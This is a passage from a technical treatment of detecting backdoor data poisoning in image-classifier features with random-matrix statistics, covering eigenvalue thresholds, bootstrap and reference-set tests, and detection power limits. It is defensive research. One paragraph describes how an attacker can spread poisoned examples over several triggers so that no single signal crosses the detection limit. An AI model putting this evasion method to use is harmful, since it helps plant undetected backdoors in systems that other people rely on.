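Ding and Yang simulated critical values only for a 10% false-alarm rate, using 5,000 white-noise tables at each of six sizes, from 100 × 200 to 1,000 × 500. The table gives the range of critical values over the six sizes.

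| r* − r₀ | Critical value of R at 10% | Critical value of R′ at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.51–4.77 | the same |
| 2 | 5.59–5.68 | 4.86–5.02 |
| 3 | 6.37–6.63 | 4.95–5.48 |
| 4 | 6.94–7.93 | 5.28–5.63 |
| 5 | 7.78–8.23 | 5.79–6.03 |

The values hardly depend on the size of the table, as the theory predicts. They rise with r*, so a high limit reduces power.

The critical value rises quickly as the false-alarm rate gets stricter. For real-valued data, the chance that two neighbouring eigenvalues lie within a small distance d of each other is proportional to d². The ratio is large when the gap in its denominator is small, so the probability that it exceeds x falls only like 1/x². Extrapolating from the 10% value for r* − r₀ = 1 gives a critical value of roughly 15 at 1% and 50 at 0.1%. A defender should simulate the exact value at the actual class size.

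These critical values reduce power considerably. The poisoned group of 250 in the running example puts λ₁ nearly 90 Tracy–Widom units above the edge. The gap between the next two eigenvalues averages about two units, so the ratio is typically around 45. The test therefore typically detects the group at the 1% level, but only about half the time at 0.1%. With a known covariance, the same group would be detected at any false-alarm rate a defender is likely to choose. At the 1% level, the ratio test needs a spike of about 1.7 to detect poisoning half the time.

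The test relies on Ding and Yang's theorem for noise whose variance differs from entry to entry. It also requires every real signal to be well above the detection limit, because a spike exactly at the limit can break the Tracy–Widom law. Under these conditions, the false-alarm rate converges to the intended one and the power converges to 1. In tests on tables with 200 examples and three strong signals, the false-alarm rate was reasonably close to the nominal 10% under three kinds of uneven noise. R′ detected weaker signals than R did.

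Onatski's test and Ding and Yang's test did less well in a later comparison. *Bias-Corrected Multiplier Bootstrap Inference for Spectral Edges of Large Covariance Matrices* (Ding, Hu and Xie, 2026) applied them and seven other methods to gene-expression data from 400 people in five known populations. Five groups with different means should produce four outliers, but Ding and Yang's method found two and Onatski's found none. On genetic variants from another 400 people in five populations, Ding and Yang's method found one outlier and Onatski's again found none. Populations with different means produce the same kind of signal as a poisoned group, so a count of zero is a missed detection.

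Clean outliers cause the opposite error. Tran and colleagues published three singular values for each class of CIFAR-10 images, which are enough to compute the ratio for r₀ = 0 and r* = 1.

| Class | Ratio, if the values belong to the data matrix | Ratio, if they belong to the covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Birds with poisoned aeroplanes | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Cats, clean | 9.6 | 8.9 |
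| Cats with poisoned cars | 10.9 | 7.3 |

At the 10% level, where the critical value is about 4.7, the test flags the two poisoned classes and the clean cats, which score higher than the poisoned birds. At the 1% level it flags none of the four classes. The clean cats probably have strong directions of their own, so r₀ = 0 is the wrong null hypothesis for them. A defender who knew that clean cats have, say, ten outliers could set r₀ = 10 and test for an eleventh. The ratio test does not require knowing the covariance, but the defender still has to know how many outliers a clean class has.

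### Shuffling each feature

Parallel analysis, a method that psychologists use to choose the number of factors in test scores, builds its null distribution from the suspect data:

1. Compute λ₁ for the class.
2. Shuffle the n values of each feature among the examples, using a separate random order for every feature.
3. Compute the top eigenvalue of the shuffled table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled tables whose top eigenvalue is at least λ₁) / (B + 1).

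A 1% test needs at least 99 shuffles. Each shuffled table has the same feature variances and tails as the original, so a defender need not estimate the noise level or assume Gaussian features. If the features are independent of one another and the examples are independent draws from one distribution, every arrangement of the table is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate is at most α for any n and p, without any limit theorem.

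But shuffling also destroys the legitimate relationships between features. The test therefore checks whether the features are independent, but the defender wants to know whether a second group is present. Two clean classes illustrate the difference. Both have 256 population eigenvalues of 0.9 and 256 of 1.1, and the 1% threshold for 5,000 examples is 1.806.

- In one class, the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.9 and 1.1. Shuffling keeps these variances, so the shuffled tables give the correct threshold.
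- In the other class, every feature has variance 1 and the features come in pairs with a correlation of 0.1. Shuffling removes the correlation and leaves white noise, so the threshold falls to 1.757. More than 99% of clean classes exceed it.

Rotating the data onto the eigenvectors of S to remove the correlations before shuffling does not work either. The variances of the rotated features are the sample eigenvalues, the largest of which is λ₁. Shuffling preserves these variances, and the top eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is at least its largest diagonal entry. Every shuffled table therefore has a top eigenvalue of at least λ₁, so the test never raises an alarm.

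The shuffling test can also miss poison. If both groups are white noise and the trigger shifts only one feature, such as a single unit that responds to the mark, the poisoned class still has independent features. The test's null hypothesis is then true, so its power equals the false-alarm rate. This problem does not arise when the shift is spread over many features. Strong clean directions cause a third failure, because shuffling spreads their variance over all the features and raises the bulk edge of the shuffled tables. As with the trace ratio, this can hide a weaker poisoned eigenvalue.

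Examples of varying length also cause false alarms, because shuffling mixes long examples with short ones. A defender can instead flip the sign of each centred entry at random, which keeps the length of every example but still removes the correlations between features.

Dobriban and Owen's deterministic version of parallel analysis computes the threshold instead of shuffling the data. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, it found the expected four outliers in the gene-expression data and three of four in the genetic variants. In simulations it was competitive for spikes of moderate size. These results show how well the method counts outliers that represent real groups, but not how often it would flag a clean class with correlated features.

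### Why resampling the examples fails

The standard bootstrap draws n examples from the class with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats. Because it resamples whole examples, it preserves the correlations between features, but it cannot supply a threshold for λ₁.

The top eigenvalue is a convex function of the covariance matrix, so its average over many bootstrap resamples is at least as large as the top eigenvalue of the average resampled matrix. That average matrix is S itself, apart from a negligible factor of 1 − 1/n. The observed λ₁ is therefore at or below the mean of its own bootstrap distribution, and a test that compares it with the upper tail almost never raises an alarm. This also holds for poisoned data, because each resample contains roughly the same proportion of poisoned examples as the original data.

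The bootstrap distribution is also centred far too high on clean data. A typical resample omits about 37% of the examples and repeats others several times. In the running example, this unevenness moves the bulk edge from 1.742 to about 2.2, a shift of more than 60 Tracy–Widom units. A defender who resampled a trusted clean class to set a threshold would miss every spike smaller than about 2. Simulating Gaussian data with covariance S gives nearly the same edge, about 2.18, because the eigenvalues of S already contain one round of sampling noise and the simulation adds another.

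El Karoui and Purdom warned in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* that the bootstrap is unreliable when p is comparable to n. Ding and colleagues describe theory under which the bootstrap works for spikes that grow faster than √n, which is about 71 times the noise level at n = 5,000. Xie lowers the requirement to n^(1/4), or about 8 times the noise level, by using suitable random weights. Both results are about the uncertainty of an outlier that is clearly present, so they don't help decide whether a weak one exists.

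### Two bootstrap papers from 2026

The multiplier bootstrap multiplies each example's contribution to S by a random weight with mean 1 instead of drawing examples with replacement. Xie's paper, from August 2026, works out the possible distributions of the reweighted matrix's top eigenvalue when the data stay fixed and only the weights vary. This part of the paper assumes that the data have no spikes.

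If the weights vary enough to affect the eigenvalue, they act like differences in example length, and the reweighted eigenvalue follows one of the Fréchet, Gumbel, Weibull or Gaussian laws described earlier. If the weights vary very little, its distribution concentrates at the observed λ₁.

Reweighting does not reproduce the Tracy–Widom law in either case, because the Tracy–Widom fluctuations come from the data, which the bootstrap holds fixed. Xie also shows that in the Gaussian case the weights shift all the leading eigenvalues together by nearly the same amount, while the gaps between them remain on the Tracy–Widom scale. Reweighting therefore gives information about where the edge is, but not about how λ₁ scatters around it. With bounded weights whose variance shrinks slowly as n grows, it gives a valid confidence interval for the edge.

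Ding and colleagues built a procedure on the same idea in July 2026. Their weights are chi-squared variables with N degrees of freedom, divided by N. These have no upper limit, but their variance, 2/N, shrinks as n grows, so Xie's results for unbounded weights with a fixed distribution do not apply. The procedure is:

1. Look up N for the given n and p. The choice comes from simulated white noise of the same size, and it was 4 for 200 features and 500 examples, 9 for 500 and 750, and 15 for 750 and 500.
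2. Choose r₀, a number larger than the number of outliers the class could have.
3. Reweight the examples B + 1 times and record the r₀-th largest eigenvalue each time.
4. Compute the mean and the standard deviation s of the first B values. Subtract the mean from the r₀-th eigenvalue of S to get the bias correction.
5. Add the bias correction to the last value. The interval for the edge extends z_{α/2} · s on either side, where z_{α/2} is the upper α/2 point of the standard normal distribution.
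6. Count every eigenvalue of S above the upper end of the interval as an outlier.

The bias correction is essential because reweighting moves the edge by order n^(−1/3+δ), for a small positive δ, while the random fluctuations it adds are only of order n^(−2/3+δ/2). Those fluctuations are deliberately a little larger than the Tracy–Widom scale of n^(−2/3), so that a Gaussian approximation holds.

Ding and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated Gaussian data with three sizes, three clean covariances and zero, one or two real outliers, using 1,000 runs each. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true edge in 93.3% to 96.0% of runs, and the 90% intervals in 87.8% to 91.4%. The method was the only one of the nine to find the expected four outliers in both genetic data sets.

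For a 1% false-alarm rate, α should be 2%, since only the upper end of the interval can cause an alarm. The method detects a spike once it exceeds the critical size by more than a margin of order n^(−1/6), while tests that use the exact edge need a margin of order n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, these margins are 0.24 and 0.06 at n = 5,000.

Steps 4 and 5 set the cut-off to the observed r₀-th eigenvalue, plus z_{α/2} · s, plus the random deviation of one bootstrap draw from the average. In the theory, the whole false-alarm rate comes from that one draw. The same clean class can therefore trigger an alarm on one run and pass on the next, so the defender should fix the random seed before an audit.

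The choice of r₀ is a more serious difficulty. Ding and colleagues suggest three times the natural logarithm of n, rounded down, which is 25 for 5,000 examples. But in white noise with 512 features, the 25th eigenvalue lies about 22 Tracy–Widom units below the first, and at α = 1% the interval extends at most six or seven units above the 25th. The cut-off would fall inside the bulk, and nearly every clean class would trigger an alarm. The coverage figures above do not test this rule, because they come from runs where r₀ was one more than the true number of outliers. Ding and colleagues report accurate counts with a larger r₀ in simulations with 200 features, so their implementation may differ from this arithmetic in some detail. A defender should first try the procedure on simulated noise of the right size, and keep r₀ just above the number of outliers expected in a clean class.

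### A trusted clean sample

A defender who has n₀ clean examples of the same class can estimate the clean covariance directly with their sample covariance matrix S₀. The matrix S₀⁻¹S compares the variance of the suspect class with that of the clean sample in every direction. If both samples are Gaussian with the same population covariance, the distribution of the eigenvalues of S₀⁻¹S does not depend on that covariance. Strong clean directions such as pose and lighting cancel because they appear in both matrices.

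In 2008 Johnstone proved that the logarithm of the top eigenvalue of this matrix follows the Tracy–Widom law approximately. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, turned the result into a detection test for radar, sonar and similar uses, where engineers can often record the noise alone. The steps for network features are:

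1. Compute L, the top eigenvalue of S₀⁻¹S. Write m = n − 1, m₀ = n₀ − 1 and M = m + m₀ − 1.
2. Compute the angles

   a = 2 arcsin √((min(p, m) − ½)/M) and b = 2 arcsin √((max(p, m) − ½)/M).

3. Compute the centre and unit on the logarithmic scale:

   μ_F = 2 log tan((a + b)/2),

   τ_F = [16 / (M² sin²(a + b) sin a sin b)]^(1/3).

4. Report an outlier if log(mL/m₀) exceeds μ_F + τ_F s_α.

With 5,000 suspect examples, 5,000 clean ones and 512 features, the centre for ln L is 0.9461 and the unit is 0.00767. The thresholds for L are 2.595 at 5%, 2.616 at 1% and 2.641 at 0.1%. They are much higher than the white-noise thresholds because the suspect and clean covariance matrices both contain sampling noise. The poisoned group in the running example raises L to about 2.93, which is about 17 units above the centre on the log scale, compared with nearly 90 when the clean covariance is known.

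Nadakuditi and Silverstein's algorithm for counting several signals, as printed, stops at the first eigenvalue above the threshold. It should count the eigenvalues above the threshold and stop at the first one below.

The price of estimating the clean covariance depends on how many clean examples there are. Nadakuditi and Silverstein derive the smallest spike that leaves a separate eigenvalue in large samples. With γ₀ = p/n₀, their formula simplifies to

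(1 + √(γ + γ₀ − γγ₀)) / (1 − γ₀).

| Clean examples | Smallest detectable spike, 512 features | Smallest detectable spike, 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.59 | test impossible |
| 2,000 | 2.12 | test impossible |
| 5,000 | 1.61 | 10.97 |
| 50,000 | 1.35 | 2.08 |
| covariance known | 1.32 | 1.91 |

The suspect class has 5,000 examples throughout. The test cannot be run with fewer clean examples than features, because S₀ then has no inverse. With 512 features, the defender needs at least about 1,900 clean examples to detect the poisoned group, whose spike is 2.19, and more for a comfortable margin.

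Nadakuditi and Silverstein checked the limit by simulation with 320 features and 960 clean examples, using 1,000 runs at each setting and a 1% false-alarm rate. The test detected the signal reliably above the limit and at close to the false-alarm rate below it. They note that the theory of how eigenvalues are distributed when signals are present is incomplete.

The method detects any difference between the two samples, so a clean sample can trigger an alarm if it comes from another source, with different cameras or backgrounds, or has another label. The clean bird and cat images used by Tran and colleagues had top eigenvalues that differed by 17% to 38%. Training creates a subtler difference. The trigger becomes visible in the network's features only if the network trains on the suspect data, but those features also differ between examples the network has trained on and new ones. The defender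 can reduce this problem by including the trusted examples in the training set. The method still relies on the Gaussian assumption, and examples of very different length can produce outliers in S that S₀ does not cancel.

### Ranking against clean reference sets

A defender with plenty of clean data can avoid distributional theory altogether. Take K clean reference sets, each with the same number of examples as the suspect class, and compute λ₁ for every one. If the suspect class is clean too, its λ₁ is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 values. The probability that it is the largest is

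1/(K + 1).

Raising an alarm whenever the suspect class ranks first therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most α if the number of reference sets K is at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 sets for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The argument holds for any feature distribution and any n and p, with or without strong clean directions, and for any other statistic, such as the trace ratio U or a gap ratio. Conformal methods, which some backdoor detectors use, rely on the same ranking argument.

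The main obstacle is the amount of clean data needed. Ninety-nine separate sets of 5,000 examples require 495,000 clean examples of a single label, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per label. Smaller sets require fewer clean examples but lower the detector's power, because they raise γ. With 500 examples per set, the defender needs 49,500 clean examples, and the poisoned group's eigenvalue of about 4.07 would usually stay below the white-noise threshold of 4.13. With 1,000 per set, the defender needs 99,000, and the group's eigenvalue is about eight Tracy–Widom units above the edge.

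Drawing many overlapping sets from a small clean pool breaks the ranking argument, because sets that share examples vary less than independent ones. Sets drawn with replacement have the inflated edge described above.

The false-alarm rate of 1/(K + 1) is an average over possible collections of reference sets, and the rate for any one collection can be higher or lower. With 99 sets, there is a 37% chance that the true rate exceeds 1% and a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%. This variation matters to a defender who uses the same references to check many classes. Using 999 sets and raising an alarm when the suspect class ranks in the top ten keeps the average at 1% and narrows the typical error to about 0.3 percentage points. It also protects against a few contaminated references, whereas a single poisoned set can suppress every alarm if the suspect class has to rank above all the references.

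A defender with about 20 reference sets can use them to estimate only the mean and standard deviation of λ₁ and take the shape of the distribution from theory. Under F₁, the upper 1% point lies 2.55 standard deviations above the mean. If λ₁ comes from a strong clean direction and is roughly Gaussian, the same threshold has a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, so the choice between the two shapes matters little. Sampling error in the mean and standard deviation matters more. With 20 sets, it raises the false-alarm rate under F₁ from 1% to between 1.5% and 2%. A heavy-tailed λ₁ would raise it further.

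### Matching the method to the data

| What the defender has | Method | What it assumes about clean data | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the suspect class, and its features pass the white-noise checks | Trace ratio U with the Tracy–Widom threshold | White noise | Small differences in variance cause false alarms |
| Only the suspect class, with features known to be nearly independent | Shuffling each feature | Independent features with any variances | Ordinary correlations cause false alarms; poison confined to one feature is invisible |
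| Only the suspect class, and a known number of clean outliers | Gap ratio | Regular edge, every outlier well separated | Clean outliers beyond the assumed number cause false alarms; low power at strict rates |
| The same, where a cut-off for the bulk edge is also useful | Bias-corrected multiplier bootstrap | Regular edge, independent examples with one covariance | Sensitive to the choice of r₀; the verdict can change between runs |
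| One clean sample of the same class, with several times more examples than features | Top eigenvalue of S₀⁻¹S | Gaussian features, same covariance in both samples | Any harmless difference between the samples causes an alarm |
| About 20 clean sets of the same size | Mean plus 2.55 standard deviations for a 1% rate | λ₁ has a Tracy–Widom or Gaussian shape | Heavy tails; sampling error of the estimates |
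| At least 1/α − 1 clean sets of the same size | Rank of λ₁ | Suspect and reference sets come from the same distribution | Needs a very large amount of clean data |

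## How large a poison signal the test can catch

The thresholds so far control false alarms. How often the test catches poison depends on the spike the poisoned group creates, ℓ = 1 + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ². If the spike is too small, λ₁ behaves as it does on clean data, so the test catches the poison no more often than it raises a false alarm.

### The transition at ℓ = 1 + √γ

In 2005 Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché found that the behaviour of λ₁ changes abruptly as the spike grows. They worked with complex data, and later papers proved the same result for real data. With unit-variance white noise and a single spike, there are two cases as n and p grow together.

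- If ℓ is below 1 + √γ, λ₁ follows the same Tracy–Widom law as on clean data, with the same centre and unit. The test's power then equals its false-alarm rate α.
- If ℓ is above 1 + √γ, λ₁ separates from the bulk and has approximately Gaussian fluctuations, with

  centre ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1) and variance (2ℓ²/n) · (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²).

The variance for complex data, which *Limits of spiked random matrices I* quotes, is half as large.

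A short calculation shows where the critical size comes from. Rotate the data so that the spike lies along the first axis. The sample variance along that axis is about ℓ. Chance correlations between this axis and the other p − 1 axes push the eigenvalue higher, and they do so more strongly when it is close to the bulk. An eigenvalue λ outside the bulk must satisfy

λ = ℓ · (1 + γA(λ)),

where A(λ) is the average of x/(λ − x) over all eigenvalues x in the bulk. As λ rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. They can therefore meet above the edge only if the right side is the larger one at the edge itself.

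The density of the bulk falls to zero at its edge, so A stays finite there, and γA equals √γ. In the running example, with 5,000 examples and 512 features, the edge is 1.32² and the right side of the equation there is 1.32ℓ, so a solution exists only if ℓ exceeds 1.32. Solving the equation for general λ gives the centre above.

A spike of ℓ = 1.32 corresponds to ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² = 0.32σ². If 5% of the class is poisoned, ‖Δ‖² must exceed about 6.7σ², a shift of 2.6σ. The group in the earlier example has a shift of 5σ, which gives a spike of 2.19. Its eigenvalue is centred at 2.38 with a standard deviation of 0.042, so the centre is almost 15 standard deviations above the 1% threshold.

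### Detecting a group and separating its members

At 5% poison, the separation lemma of Tran and colleagues requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 120σ², almost 18 times the squared shift at which detection becomes possible. Part of the gap comes from loose constants. Removal worked well in their experiments even though their data didn't meet the condition. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the reported movement of the class mean implies a squared shift of about 4,600 for the birds and 6,500 for the cats, while the lemma requires about 18,800 and 13,700 if σ² is taken as the largest clean variance.

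The rest of the gap exists because two Gaussian groups 2.6σ apart overlap. A cut-off midway between their means misplaces about 10% of each group, even if the defender knows the direction Δ exactly. Among 5,000 examples, that is about 460 clean and 24 poisoned ones. More data does not reduce this overlap, but it makes the poisoned group easier to detect. With 20,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, the critical shift falls from 2.6σ to 1.8σ.

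A fixed number of poisoned examples is harder to detect in a larger class. For a small group of k examples, the critical squared shift is roughly √(np)/k times σ², which grows with n. A group of 250 needs a shift of 2.6σ to be detectable among 5,000 examples and 3.6σ among 20,000. Splitting a large class into smaller batches does not help if the poison is spread evenly over them, because each batch then has the same ε and a larger γ.

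Wider layers also raise the critical size. Nadakuditi and Silverstein point out a similar effect for sensor arrays, where adding sensors can reduce the number of signals a detector can identify. A shift of 4σ at 5% poison gives a spike of 1.76, which is above the critical size for 512 features but below the critical size of 1.91 for 4,096 features. A defender who adds layers to the feature vector therefore loses power unless the trigger also shifts the new features.

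An attacker can keep each spike below the critical size by dividing the poisoned examples among several triggers. Suppose the 250 poisoned examples carry five different triggers, 50 examples each, and every trigger shifts the features by 5σ in its own perpendicular direction. The covariance then has five spikes of at most 1.25 instead of one of 2.19, and all five are below the critical size. Bloemendal and Virág (2011), in *Limits of spiked random matrices II*, proved that the top eigenvalues of real-valued data with several spikes go through the same kind of transition. However, the network may not learn a trigger that appears in only 50 examples.

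### Close to the critical size

The Gaussian formula becomes unreliable just above the critical size. The table applies it to the running example with the 1% threshold of 1.7566.

| Spike ℓ | Shift at 5% poison | Centre of λ₁ | Standard deviation | Centre's distance above the edge, in standard deviations | Power from the Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.325 | 2.6σ | 1.742 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.1% |
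| 1.36 | 2.8σ | 1.747 | 0.012 | 0.4 | 22% |
| 1.40 | 2.9σ | 1.758 | 0.017 | 0.95 | 54% |
| 1.45 | 3.1σ | 1.780 | 0.020 | 1.8 | 87% |
| 1.50 | 3.2σ | 1.807 | 0.023 | 2.8 | 98.6% |
| 1.60 | 3.6σ | 1.873 | 0.027 | 4.8 | over 99.9% |

The first row cannot be right because power cannot drop below the 1% false-alarm rate. For the same random draws, λ₁ never falls when the spike grows.

At ℓ = 1.40, the standard deviation of 0.017 is larger than the 0.016 gap between the centre and the edge at 1.742. The formula ignores the bulk and puts 17% of outcomes below the edge. But λ₁ is always at least as large as the top eigenvalue of the other 511 directions, which fluctuates around the edge according to its own Tracy–Widom law. When the centre is this close to the edge, both the signal and the bulk influence λ₁, and neither limit law describes it.

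Bloemendal and Virág found the laws that connect the two cases for real data. Their theorem in *Limits of spiked random matrices I* measures the position of a spike relative to the critical size by

w = κ · (1 − (ℓ − 1)/√γ), where κ = (n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2))^(−2/3).

A spike at the critical size has w = 0, a weaker one has positive w, and a stronger one has negative w. If w tends to a fixed number as n and p grow, the rescaled top eigenvalue (λ₁ − edge)/τ converges to a distribution that depends only on w. Since κ grows like n^(1/3), these spikes lie within a distance of order n^(−1/3) of the critical size.

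The limiting variable is −Λ₀, where Λ₀ is the smallest value of

∫ (f′(x)² + x f(x)²) dx + w f(0)² + 2 ∫ f(x)² db(x)

over functions f on the positive half-line with ∫ f² = 1. Here b is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that supplies the noise. The function f is the limit of the top eigenvector after a rotation that puts the spike at the origin, so the spike appears only in the term w f(0)². If w is large and positive, any weight at the origin is costly, which forces f(0) to zero and gives F₁. If w is very negative, f concentrates at the origin, and λ₁ leaves the bulk.

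These laws have no simple closed form for real data. The distribution function F(s; w) solves a linear equation,

∂F/∂s + 2 ∂²F/∂w² + (s − w²) ∂F/∂w = 0,

with F tending to 1 when s and w both grow and to 0 as w → −∞. One numerical solution covers every n and p. For complex data, the law exactly at the critical size is the square of F₁, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a power of about 18% there. Real data need their own calculation.

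The window is wide at the sizes defenders work with. The table gives the spikes with w between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the simpler laws are a reasonable first approximation.

| Examples × features | κ | Critical size | Spikes with w between 3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 × 512 | 6.6 | 1.32 | 1.18 to 1.46 |
| 5,000 × 4,096 | 10.4 | 1.91 | 1.64 to 2.17 |
| 500 × 512 | 5.0 | 2.01 | 1.41 to 2.62 |

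Power rises gradually from the false-alarm rate towards 1 over a window of spike sizes around the critical size, so a spike slightly below the critical size still has some chance of detection. Halving the width of this window takes eight times as many examples and eight times as many features.

### Simulating the power

The simplest way to get power inside the window is to simulate it. The proof in *Limits of spiked random matrices I* starts by rotating the data table into a matrix with entries only on the diagonal and just below it, and the spike changes a single entry of that matrix. For n examples and p features, with p smaller than n, the steps are:

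1. Fill the diagonal with independent chi variables (square roots of chi-squared variables) with n − 1, n − 2, …, n − p degrees of freedom. Fill the positions just below the diagonal with independent chi variables with p − 1, p − 2, …, 1 degrees of freedom.
2. Multiply the first diagonal entry by √ℓ.
3. Square the largest singular value and divide by n − 1. The result has the distribution of λ₁/σ².
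4. Repeat and count the share of draws above the threshold.

With 10,000 draws the standard error is at most half a percentage point. Setting ℓ = 1 checks the false-alarm rate. Using the same random numbers for every ℓ gives a power curve that never decreases, which makes it easier to find the spike that reaches a chosen power.

The simulation treats the signal as Gaussian, but an attacker usually inserts a fixed number of examples that all have nearly the same shift. Johnstone and Nadler compare these two kinds of signal and find that λ₁ fluctuates less when the group means are fixed, because the strength of the signal no longer varies from sample to sample. Removing that part of the variance from the formula for wide layers leaves

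(2/n) · (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) · (2ℓ − 1 + γ).

At ℓ = 1.5 in the running example, the standard deviation falls only from 0.0231 to 0.0223. For the group with a spike of 2.19, it falls by about 15%, but the test catches that group anyway.

### A formula for narrow layers

Johnstone and Nadler also approximate the whole distribution of λ₁ for small tables, where limits in n and p are of little use. They hold n and p fixed and let the signal become strong. In units of the noise level, their approximation for a Gaussian spike is

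λ₁ ≈ [ℓA + B + BC/(ℓA)] / (n − 1),

where A, B and C are independent chi-squared variables with n − 1, p − 1 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. The term ℓA is the variance along the spike. B is the first contribution of the other p − 1 directions, and the last term is a further correction. A single numerical integration gives the power when the correction is small enough to replace by its average.

The formulas were checked on a related problem: testing whether several known groups have equal means when the noise covariance is estimated from the same data. Each setting used 200,000 simulated data sets. The table shows results at a 1% false-alarm rate. The noncentrality measures how far apart the means are.

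| Features | Groups × samples per group | Noncentrality | Simulated power | Power from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10 | 10 | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 3 × 10 | 40 | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 6 × 20 | 10 | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 6 × 20 | 20 | 31.2% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 6 × 20 | 40 | 82.8% | 79.5% |

The formula works well when there are few features and the signal is strong. It usually understates the power for weak signals because it ignores cases where noise alone produces the largest eigenvalue. Johnstone and Nadler warn that the error grows with the number of features. *Numerical computation for the exact distribution of Roy's largest root statistic* (2022) confirms this with exact calculations, which show that Johnstone and Nadler's values are inaccurate for a weak signal in many dimensions.

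For a layer with 512 features the error is severe. The average of the approximation is about ℓ + γ + γ/ℓ. The true centre is

ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1) = ℓ + γ(1 + 1/ℓ + 1/ℓ² + …),

so the approximation stops after two terms of an infinite series. The missing terms add up to γ/(ℓ(ℓ − 1)). At ℓ = 1.5 they amount to 0.137, and the approximation puts the average of λ₁ at 1.67, below the bulk edge. It gives a power of about 0.3% for a spike that the Gaussian formula catches 98.6% of the time.

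At ℓ = 1.2, with 5,000 examples and only 10 features, the terms missing from the formula total 0.008, a third of the standard deviation. The formula therefore suits a defender who tests a few features, and simulation is safer in all other cases.

### Signals below the critical size

A spike below the critical size does not move λ₁ in large samples, but it slightly changes the histogram of all the eigenvalues. In *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013) study the likelihood ratio of the eigenvalues with and without a spike of size ℓ. When ℓ is below the critical size, the logarithm of this ratio has a Gaussian limit, and its variance determines the highest power that any test based on the eigenvalues can reach against that spike.

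Write r = (ℓ − 1)/√γ for the spike's size as a share of the critical one, and θ² = −ln(1 − r²). With a known noise level, the highest power at a false-alarm rate α is

1 − Φ(z_α − θ/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z_α its upper α point. If the noise level is unknown, √((θ² − r²)/2) replaces θ/√2. The table evaluates these bounds for the running example at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also includes an older test by John, which uses the average squared eigenvalue divided by the square of the average eigenvalue.

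| Spike ℓ | λ₁ test, large-sample limit | John's test | Upper bound, unknown noise level | Upper bound, known noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 5% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| 1.26 | 5% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| 1.29 | 5% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| 1.30 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 29% |

Onatski and colleagues simulated the limit of the likelihood-ratio test, which searches over all spike sizes below the critical one, and found its power close to the bound throughout. To apply the test to data, they recommend computing the exact likelihood ratio as a contour integral for each spike size on a grid, using twice the largest log-likelihood ratio as the test statistic, and finding the critical value by simulating white noise. A simpler approximation uses the sum of ln(z₀ − λⱼ) over all eigenvalues, with z₀ = ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1). It fails if z₀ is below λ₁ for any spike size on the grid, because it then includes the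 logarithm of a negative number.

They argue that calling the critical size an impossibility threshold is too pessimistic, since the bound rises to 1 as the spike approaches it from below. But in the running example, even with a known noise level, the bound reaches 50% only at a spike of about 1.319, within 0.001 of the critical size. At n = 5,000, the near-critical window is far wider than 0.001. Their theory assumes a spike at a fixed distance from the critical size, and they leave spikes that approach the critical size for future work. For a defender, the realistic gain is from 5% to perhaps 10% or 20%.

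These tests also depend much more on the white-noise model. John's statistic served earlier as a sensitive check of that model. A spike of 1.29 moves it by 0.4 standard deviations, but feature variances that differ from their average by only 2% move it by a full standard deviation. The variances in a clean class of a real network differ by much more, so an alarm from such a test would be very weak evidence of poison.

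A test that uses more than the eigenvalues of S can do better when the poison has a known structure. Suppose the trigger shifts only one of the 512 features, by 2σ, in 5% of the examples. The spike is then 1.19, which is below the critical size, but the variance of that feature is also 1.19, with a standard error of about 0.02. The largest of 512 clean variances would typically be about 1.06, so a defender who checks the variance of each feature would notice the shifted one, provided the features of a clean class have equal variances or the defender knows what those variances should be.

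### Working out the smallest detectable shift

A defender can calculate in advance which poison the test would miss, using only the class size, the layer width and the chosen threshold.

1. Choose the false-alarm rate, the power (for example 95%) and the smallest poisoned fraction ε that matters.
2. Compute the threshold t in units of σ², and γ = p/n.
3. Find the value of ℓ above 1 + √γ at which the centre of λ₁ lies z standard deviations above t, using the formulas for the Gaussian case. For 95% power, z = 1.645.
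4. Compute w for this ℓ. If w is above about −4, check the power by simulation and adjust ℓ until it is right.
5. Convert the spike into a shift:

   ‖Δ‖ = σ √((ℓ − 1) / (ε(1 − ε))).

The table carries out steps 1 to 3 and 5 for a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% power.

| Examples × features | Critical ℓ | ℓ for 95% power | w | Shift at 5% poison | Shift at 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 × 512 | 1.32 | 1.47 | −3.2 | 3.2σ | 6.9σ |
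| 5,000 × 4,096 | 1.91 | 2.18 | −3.1 | 5.0σ | 10.9σ |
| 500 × 512 | 2.01 | 2.76 | −3.7 | 6.1σ | 13.3σ |

These shifts are starting points, because all three values of w require the simulation in step 4. The 5σ group, which is easy to detect with 512 features, would only just reach 95% power with 4,096.

The calculation assumes white noise. If the defender instead compares the class with a clean reference sample, the critical sizes are the larger ones given earlier, so 95% power also requires a larger spike.

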